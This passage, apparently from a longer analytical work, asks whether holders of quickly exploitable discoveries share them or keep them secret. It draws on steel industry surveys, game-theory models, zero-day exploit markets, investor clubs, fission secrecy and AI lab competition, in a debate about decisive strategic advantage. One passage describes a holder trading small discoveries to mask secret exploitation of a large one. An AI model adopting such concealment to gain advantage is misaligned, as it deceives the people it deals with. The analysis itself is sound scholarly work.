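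Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers at minimills and specialty steel firms. In the previous year, 85 percent had received a request for specific technical information from someone at another firm, and only 2 percent of those had never given an answer. Since the survey included specialty steelmakers, these results seem to conflict with Quanex's claim that such firms kept their secrets.

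Schrader argues that how much a firm loses by sharing information depends on what the firms compete over. Steel firms competed on quality, so a firm that advised a competitor on removing flaws from rolled steel could lose customers. Advice on making a bearing last longer was safer because, although it would cut the competitor's costs, steel prices didn't follow costs closely, and the competitor would probably keep the saving as profit. Managers told him that by custom a firm didn't pass on what it had learned from another and could only refer a third firm to the source. This reduced the danger of resale.

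### Which know-how the firms kept

Von Hippel explains the pattern with two quantities. R is what a piece of know-how earns a firm when its trading partner has it too, and ΔR is the extra it earns when the partner doesn't. Two firms each start with one piece. If they swap, each earns 2R. If neither shares, each earns R + ΔR. A firm that takes the other's know-how and gives nothing in return earns 2R + ΔR.

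Suppose R is 60 and ΔR is 20. Each firm earns 120 if both share their know-how and 80 if neither does, but a firm can earn 140 by cheating while the other shares. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. With von Hippel's payoffs, repeated dealings can sustain sharing if the discount factor is at least ΔR/R, which is one third here.

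If ΔR is larger than R, the required factor is above 1, so no amount of patience can sustain the exchange. In the earlier licensing example, an invention earned 900 for one firm alone and 400 for each of two, so R was 400 and ΔR was 500. If two firms each had one such invention, for different products, each would earn 900 by keeping its own and 800 by swapping, so they would not share even if they trusted each other.

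Most of the know-how in von Hippel's study was far less valuable than a quickly exploitable discovery. One waferboard maker's machine kept jamming, and competitors told the firm how to prevent this by regulating the moisture in the wood. The firm could have tolerated the jams or found the answer itself. Utilities in different regions, which don't compete, shared know-how extensively. In the oil and chemical industries, where know-how tends to be very valuable, firms were more likely to sell formal licences than to exchange it informally.

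The firms didn't always judge correctly. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape. Ordinary wire rod cost $284 a ton to make at the time. The minimill kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most of what they knew, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and resumed after the government awarded it. A competitor could usually work out the same know-how alone, but not before the deadline, so exclusive possession became valuable for a few months. Whether knowledge is safe to trade can therefore change from month to month, depending on whether the rival has time to find it independently.

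Both steel studies cover an industry that progressed mostly in small steps, so they provide little evidence about what the same engineers would have done with a method that could put every competitor out of business.

### Scientists who share before the race is over

Scientists also compete, since the first to make a discovery usually gets the credit. The philosopher Michael Strevens asked whether self-interested research groups would agree to share everything they know. In his model, a group may fail to make the discovery, so its chance of getting the credit depends on both its chance of succeeding and its chance of being first if the other group would succeed too. He calls the second its *race-clinching probability*.

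Suppose the leading group has a 60 percent chance of making the discovery if it has enough time, the second group has a 40 percent chance, and the leader wins 80 percent of the races in which both would succeed. The leader's overall chance of winning is then about 55 percent, and the second group's is about 21 percent. If sharing raises their chances of making the discovery to 70 and 60 percent, and the leader still wins 80 percent of the races in which both would succeed, their overall chances of winning rise to about 62 and 26 percent, so both should share.

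Strevens found that several kinds of sharing, such as sharing that speeds up both groups by the same factor, leave each group's chance of clinching the race unchanged. This does not hold when sharing speeds up one group more than the other. If sharing let the second group catch up completely, so that each won half the close races, the leader's overall chance would fall to 49 percent, and it would do better to keep its results.

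The holder of a finished discovery is in that position. It has nothing to learn from a rival that lacks the discovery, while sharing the discovery would let the rival catch up completely.

The philosopher Remko Heesen modelled research projects with several stages. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish it at once for credit, but this helps competitors with the next stage. Or the scientist can keep it secret, get a head start on the next stage, and hope to claim credit for both later. Heesen found that scientists will publish each stage if the credit is proportional to its difficulty, or if earlier stages bring more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones.

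Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on two equally difficult stages, each worth 1 unit of credit. One has finished the first stage, and the other will publish as soon as she finishes it. If he publishes now, he gets 1 for certain and has an even chance of another 1, for an expected total of 1.5. If he keeps the result, he has an even chance of finishing the second stage before she finishes the first, which would bring him 2. Otherwise she gets the credit for the first stage, and he has an even chance at the second. Keeping the result therefore gives him an expected 1.25, so he should publish.

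But if the second stage is worth 10, publishing brings an expected 6 and secrecy brings 8. When nearly all of a project's reward comes from its last step, everyone has a reason to keep the earlier steps secret, even if those steps are no harder than the last one.

### A long future can cause conflict

In most of these examples, a longer or more valuable future makes sharing easier. But when winning today brings a lasting advantage, such a future can make sharing harder, because it also makes that advantage worth more.

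Suppose two agents divide an income of 10 a year equally, but each has to spend 2 a year on guarding its half. Each is left with 3. Alternatively, they can fight. A fight destroys 4 of this year's income, and the winner takes everything from then on and no longer needs guards. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 1 this year and 5 in every later year. Fighting is better if

1 + 5δ/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ),

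which means a discount factor above 0.5. In the example at the start of this section, a factor above 0.5 made the firms share. Here it makes the agents fight, since patient agents care more about escaping the cost of guards forever than about this year's losses.

A shift in power can have the same effect, as Tingley found in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). In his experiment, two players divided 1 point in each round. Player A proposed a division, and if player B rejected it, a lottery gave one of them the whole point in that round and every later one. The lottery took 0.2 points from each player. A had a 30 percent chance of winning it in the first round and 70 percent from the second round on, so B's best time to reject a proposal was the first round. Tingley compares his work in spirit with Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000).

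The game had a 70 percent chance of continuing after each round in half of the sessions, and a 30 percent chance in the other half. At 70 percent, B expects about 2.1 from rejecting an offer in the first round but only about 1.6 from accepting, even if A offers the whole point, because later offers will be poor. The theory therefore predicts that B will reject every first offer. At 30 percent, B expects only 0.8 from rejecting, and A can avoid a fight by offering 0.73.

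Seventy-two students played for real money, 36 in each version. Each played against everyone else in the session, and then they all played the whole series again. In the first series, the two versions had almost the same rejection rate, about 55 percent. In the second, players rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it wasn't. The one-sided p-value for that difference was 0.08, which is fairly weak evidence. The difference was larger among offers of at least 0.7, where the rates were 61 and 35 percent.

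Tingley attributes the change between the two series to learning. The players were still far from the theory, which predicted rejection rates of 100 percent and zero. Those who should have offered 0.73 under the theory offered 0.63 on average in the second series, which helps explain why so many offers failed in the version where the theory predicted no fighting.

Tingley also mentions a 2009 working paper by McBride and Skaperdas, who had independently run an experiment with a different model and found that a longer future led to less efficient outcomes.

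A rival is in B's position if it knows the holder is about to become much stronger. The longer it expects to live with the consequences, the more reason it has to attack now.

### A long future can also delay agreement

Agents have to agree on terms before they can keep to them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models the two problems together. Two states first bargain over two possible agreements, each holding out for the one it prefers until one state gives way. They then have to keep the agreement in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Caring more about the future makes the agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each state more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers.

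Let x and y be the first state's yearly benefit under the two agreements, out of a total of 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be the yearly costs to the two states of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Suppose one agreement gives the first state 0.75 a year and the other gives it 0.25, and each state loses 0.25 a year without an agreement. The expected delay is five years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and ten years at 5 percent. More patient states hold out longer because getting the agreement they prefer is worth more to them, an extra 5 at the 10 percent rate and an extra 10 at the 5 percent rate.

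Fearon's model allows only two agreements, and one side may concede immediately. Real negotiators can often settle on terms between the two. But a valuable relationship does have the drawback the model describes, because both sides have a reason to fight over its terms.

Fearon's condition also helps show why a very unequal division is fragile. Suppose a party that broke the agreement would receive 1.2 a year until the other noticed, and would then lose 0.25 a year. A party that receives half the benefits keeps the agreement if one unit of benefit at the time of detection is worth at least 0.48 units to it today. A party that receives only a ninth, as the rival did under the Nash division, keeps it only if that figure is at least 0.75. Because the holder's strong position earns it most of the proceeds, the rival has less reason to cooperate.

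Fearon adds that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect any agreement to fail, so long arguments over terms are more likely when the parties think they could enforce a deal. A holder that can finish exploiting its discovery in five seconds has no reason to start such an argument, and one that needs a year will probably finish before a five-year negotiation ends.

### What repetition can cover

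Repeated dealings work best for discoveries that save trouble without deciding who wins. Most of the steelmakers' know-how was of this kind, and the firm that shared it would soon need help with something else. They also work for unfinished ideas if the other side is likely to improve them and share the improvements.

In the running example, sharing leaves the holder about 250,000 worse off than exclusive use. Future dealings worth 250,000 to the holder could cover that loss if they were certain to continue. But if both agents have the discovery, there is a 90 percent chance that one of them wins a million units. If the winner then no longer needs the other, the dealings continue only in the remaining 10 percent of cases. They would therefore have to be worth 2.5 million to cover the loss, which is more than the prize.

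Agents that expect such a discovery could agree to share only their smaller ones, much as the aerospace engineers did between contracts. Everyday cooperation then doesn't depend on promises that nobody would keep. But if an agent that has shared something every month suddenly stops, its rivals have a reason to start looking for what it has found. A holder that wants to avoid this will keep trading small discoveries while it exploits the large one in secret.

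## What holders of quickly exploitable discoveries have done

Nobody on record has held a discovery that would bring most of the world's wealth within days, let alone most of the universe, so real cases can't show what a holder would do with a prize as large as Yudkowsky's argument assumes. But people have held secrets that met only some of his premises. A software flaw, for example, can be quick to use but worth little to the person who found it. Nuclear fission took years to exploit, though it was immensely powerful. The record also overrepresents sharing, because a holder that uses its secret alone and never mentions it leaves nothing to study.

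### Software flaws

A *zero-day vulnerability* is a software security flaw that has no publicly released fix. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines 207 exploits that one private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. The group's members work partly in the *grey market*, where researchers write exploits for governments and private customers. After finding a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

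The flaws the group found had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from discovery to public disclosure. About a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the group's stock. At that rate, the chance that someone else would disclose a given flaw during the 22 days it takes to build an exploit is less than half a percent.

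The true rate may be higher. If flaws with an average life of 6.9 years came to light at a constant rate, about 13 percent would come to light in the first year. However, the average life is based on only the 127 exploits with complete dates, while the reported yearly rate is a median over one-year periods. The sample also lacks the group's newest exploits, which the group withheld from the researchers, according to The Intercept (2017).

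Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris made a higher estimate, which Herr gave in a joint presentation with Ablon and other colleagues. The three looked at 2,649 flaws in four widely used pieces of software and found that 10.1 percent had more than one discoverer. The figure ranged from 2.4 percent for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, to 21.9 percent for Google's Android. They put the overall rate at 10 to 15 percent. Another study by RAND, the research organisation that published Ablon and Bogart's report, gives average life spans of about three years for flaws in IT infrastructure and less for flaws in other software. It draws on a public catalogue, which leaves out flaws that are still secret.

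Even if the chance of someone else reporting the flaw is 15 percent a year, a finder that needs 22 days has about a 99 percent chance of finishing before that happens. This counts as very fast exploitation under the timing rule. But these estimates can't include rivals that find the same flaw and keep quiet, so more of them may know about it than an intelligence agency thinks.

### Why finders sell

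Many people who find software flaws sell them, even though the flaws can be exploited quickly. Most of these finders lack the means or the wish to exploit the flaws themselves. A researcher who can get into a foreign ministry's computers has no use for the ministry's letters, and using the flaw to break into a bank would be a crime. An intelligence agency has analysts to read the letters and its own government's legal authority to obtain them. If the flaw is worth 10,000 to the researcher and a million to the agency, they can easily agree on a price.

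The agency's goals differ from the researcher's, but it isn't competing with him for anything he could win alone. Once he has sold the exploit, the customer decides whether and how to use it. A researcher who cares about this can report the flaw to the software's maker instead, for a fee or recognition. Ablon and Bogart say more people are doing so, partly because companies now run programmes that pay for such reports.

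Refusing to sell would also give the researcher little power over the buyer. Ablon and Bogart conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable exploit for almost any target, so a buyer who is refused can usually find another flaw. In Yudkowsky's case, by contrast, the rival has no substitute for the holder's discovery.

Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted an average of 1.4 years, compared with 6.9 for the whole sample. This may be because sellers still know the secret and may sell it again or reveal it by accident, or because finders sell the flaws they expect others to discover soon and keep the rest. Either would lower the price a careful buyer should pay.

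Governments face a harder choice than private sellers because their own citizens use the vulnerable software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. If flaws last long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, an honest review would seldom lead to disclosure. Yet the presentation by Herr and colleagues cites a disclosure rate of 91 percent.

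Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low rediscovery rate, and both give some support to keeping flaws secret. Software may contain so many flaws that repairing one protects people very little, or flaws may be so hard to find that an adversary is unlikely to find the same one. The argument for disclosure is that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much when the damage would be severe.

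The disputed rate can determine whether a government should keep a flaw secret or disclose it. Suppose keeping the flaw secret for a year is worth 10 to the government, and an adversary that found it would do 100 in damage. If the adversary's chance of finding it is 5.7 percent, the expected damage is 5.7 and the government should keep the flaw secret. If the chance is 15 percent, the expected damage is 15 and the government should disclose the flaw. A private seller that doesn't bear the damage has no reason to make this calculation.

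### Fund managers who share their ideas

*Why Do Fund Managers Identify and Share Profitable Ideas?* (Crawford, Gray and Kern, 2017) studies professional investors who tell one another which shares they think are mispriced. The data come from the Value Investors Club, a private website with no more than 250 members, most of whom manage hedge funds of $50 million to $250 million. Members write under pseudonyms. Only members can read an idea for the first 45 days, after which anyone can.

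The ideas were good on average. Gray and Kern's earlier draft, *Do Fund Managers Identify and Share Profitable Ideas?*, covers 3,273 recommendations from 2000 to 2008. Shares that members recommended buying earned about 1.38 percent a month more than the draft's main statistical model predicted. The evidence on shares they recommended betting against was weaker. CFA Institute's *Do Good Investment Managers Give Away Great Ideas?* (2012), which summarises a later draft, reports almost no extra return on companies worth more than $2 billion.

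Crawford and colleagues conclude that members share partly to get feedback. In October 2009, one member recommended buying shares in the oil company Seahawk Drilling. The next day, another replied with more than 3,000 words arguing that the shares would fall. A third read the debate and decided not to buy at any price, saying that the same research would have taken him a week. Gray and Kern found that more than 91 percent of the recommendations they checked for comments had at least one, and the average was about 12.

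Members also share to attract other buyers. In the earlier trading example, a share was underpriced by 60 and its price rose by 1 with every unit anyone bought. A small fund that can afford only 10 units leaves a gap of 50, so it makes 50 on each unit, or 500 in total, when the market corrects the price. If that takes three years, the gain is worth about 376 today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. If the fund tells richer investors as soon as it has bought, they may close the gap within days, giving the fund its 500 almost at once.

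The fund has to buy before it shares its idea, or the others will push up the price first. Gray and Kern say the club's members follow this order, but their direct evidence is anecdotal. In December 2002, a member recommending some thinly traded bonds explained that "self-interest precluded" posting the idea earlier, because building a position took a few months.

Gray and Kern tested whether members shared ideas only to attract buyers. If so, members should have posted their ideas as widely as possible. Over ten months in 2008, only 19 of 456 ideas also appeared within fifteen days on SumZero, a similar website for professional investors. This suggests that members had other motives too, though some may not have belonged to SumZero.

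The draft also finds some support for a third motive, diversification. A manager with only a few good ideas can put all his money into them or add ordinary investments. Sharing gives him access to other people's good ideas, so he can spread his money without giving up as much profit. The club requires each member to submit at least two ideas a year in exchange for access to several hundred others.

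These managers keep an idea to themselves while they buy, and share it once they have little more to gain from it. Their rivals' purchases then raise the value of what they already own. But in Yudkowsky's case, the holder loses resources when the rival uses the discovery. The data also leave out every idea that members never shared. The member with the bonds had kept one private for months, and a fund rich enough to close a price gap alone would have little reason to post it.

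### Nuclear fission

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists in several countries confirmed the result within weeks. They then wanted to know whether each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, which would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1936 he assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 2 February 1939, by then living in New York, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who headed the leading French group, to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing work on chain reactions. He feared above all that Germany would build a bomb.

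In March, two teams at Columbia University, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, found the extra neutrons. Fermi thought a bomb was a remote possibility and disliked secrecy, but he agreed to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's team had found the neutrons too and published the result on 18 March. In April, Joliot-Curie declined to join the delay. An American group had already announced related findings, and he doubted that everyone would comply. His team could also have lost the credit by waiting.

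The Columbia teams then published too. On 22 April, the French team published an estimate of about 3.5 new neutrons for each split atom, which was too high but made a chain reaction look likely. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about the possible uses of uranium, and officials held a first meeting before the end of the month.

Fission was the most powerful discovery described here, but it was a poor candidate for exclusive use. Teams in Paris and New York found the neutrons within weeks of each other, while building a bomb took until 1945 and required an enormous industrial effort. Because rediscovery was so quick and exploitation so slow, one team's silence would have achieved little. Szilard needed an agreement among all the teams, and any of them could end it by publishing. He was willing to share the discovery with others, but wanted to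 keep it from a rival whose success he regarded as a disaster.

The physicists became more secretive after the war began. In October 1939, Joliot-Curie's team deposited a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences. In 1940, at Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe later concluded from his own measurements that graphite was unsuitable, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference Fermi's figure would have made, since German officials also considered the cost of purifying graphite.

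Secrecy was still incomplete. In June 1940, two physicists in California published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. American journals then began sending sensitive papers to a committee that could ask authors to delay publication. The committee worked better than Szilard's private appeals because it covered nearly all American physicists at once.

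But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

### Researchers who share part of a secret

Nelson (2016), in *How to Share "A Really Good Secret"*, asked how researchers manage the tension between sharing and secrecy. He drew on 46 interviews and 58 oral histories about four techniques. The two from biotechnology were recombinant DNA, which inserts foreign DNA into an organism, and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies small amounts of DNA. The two from digital audio were a way of synthesising realistic instrument sounds and the compression method behind MP3 files.

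Nelson found that researchers used four tactics, often in combination: they shared with people they trusted, withheld part of what they knew, delayed sharing, or took out patents first. Herb Heyneker, a researcher at the biotechnology firm Genentech, spent almost two weeks in a Zurich laboratory teaching its staff recombinant DNA methods. But in a conference talk that a competitor attended, he described a molecule's structure and left out its DNA sequence, which Genentech considered too valuable to reveal.

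Herb Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who invented recombinant DNA, disagreed about when to disclose it. Boyer wanted to talk about it at an important meeting, where he could get feedback, while Cohen wanted to wait until it was in print. Nelson learned little about researchers' concerns from whether they worked for a university or a company. University researchers worried about losing patents, and company researchers worried about somebody else publishing first.

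Trust worked best when people shared discoveries in person. One company researcher compared this to telling a friend a secret at lunch, and publication to standing on a chair and announcing it to the whole cafeteria. Another researcher relied on people valuing their relationship with him more than anything they could gain by exploiting what he told them. In the earlier examples of repeated dealings, this condition failed when the discovery was too valuable.

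Nelson's researchers rarely had to choose between telling a rival everything and telling it nothing. Most could describe a result without explaining how to reproduce it, or teach a method after applying for a patent. A holder of Yudkowsky's five-second trick might not be able to reveal only part of it. Nelson also chose techniques that transformed their fields, which they could hardly have done if their inventors had kept them secret. The interviews are therefore weaker evidence of how often people share valuable knowledge than of how they share it.

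### An experiment with hidden treasure

Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested the effect of giving the first discoverer exclusive rights to search nearby. Groups of four players looked for treasure on a board of hexagons. About 5 percent of the hexagons held treasure, always in clusters of three. The first treasure anyone found in a cluster was worth 320, and the other two 80 each. After the first find, a search next to it had at least a one in three chance of finding another.

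In each round, players learned their own cost of searching, which varied from 5 to 35, and chose whether to search. Everyone could see successful searches, but only the searcher could see a failed one. The discoverer of a cluster had the sole right to search next to the first treasure in 15 groups, while anyone could search there in another 15. Another 34 people played alone, and all 154 participants played four games of 50 rounds.

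In theory, protection should encourage players to look for new clusters, since the finder can expect more of the later treasure. It should also reduce searching around known clusters, because players no longer have to compete there. In the experiment, players searched for new clusters in 60 percent of the relevant rounds with protection and 53 percent without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Protection did significantly lower the search rate just after someone had found a new cluster, from 90 percent to 78 percent.

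Lampert and colleagues suggest that players responded too weakly to the large reward because they rarely received it. People who learn from experience often give rare events too little weight. As a check, the researchers reduced the first treasure's value from 320 to 260 for some solo players, which did not significantly change how much they searched.

Protection also reduced the number of searches groups needed for each treasure they found from 8.4 to about 7, because without it players often searched for treasure that somebody else took first.

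Players in the protected groups searched more just after seeing someone else find treasure, even though they couldn't search near that find. News of a success may therefore raise the rediscovery rate even if it gives rivals no useful information.

The experiment doesn't show whether people prefer exclusive use, because the rules decided who could use a find, and players couldn't choose to hide or sell it. The stakes also differ from those in note 96. A finder in the experiment received 320 whatever the others did, and protection affected only the other 160 in the cluster, whereas in Yudkowsky's case nearly the whole prize depends on nobody else having the discovery. Lampert and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which protection reduced innovation and two in which it had little or no effect.

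### AI developers

The leading AI companies sell access to their models over the internet but keep many of their training methods private. This lets them trade without selling the discovery, much like Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. A company can also use a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers, which gives it a period of exclusive use.

That period may be short. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from customers, partly for competitive reasons. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published the model itself and a description of its training.

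We can't tell from one case how long such leads usually last. But if rivals took four months on average to catch up, and were equally likely to do so at any time, a company that needed a week to exploit a discovery would have about a 94 percent chance of finishing first, compared with about 5 percent for one that needed a year.
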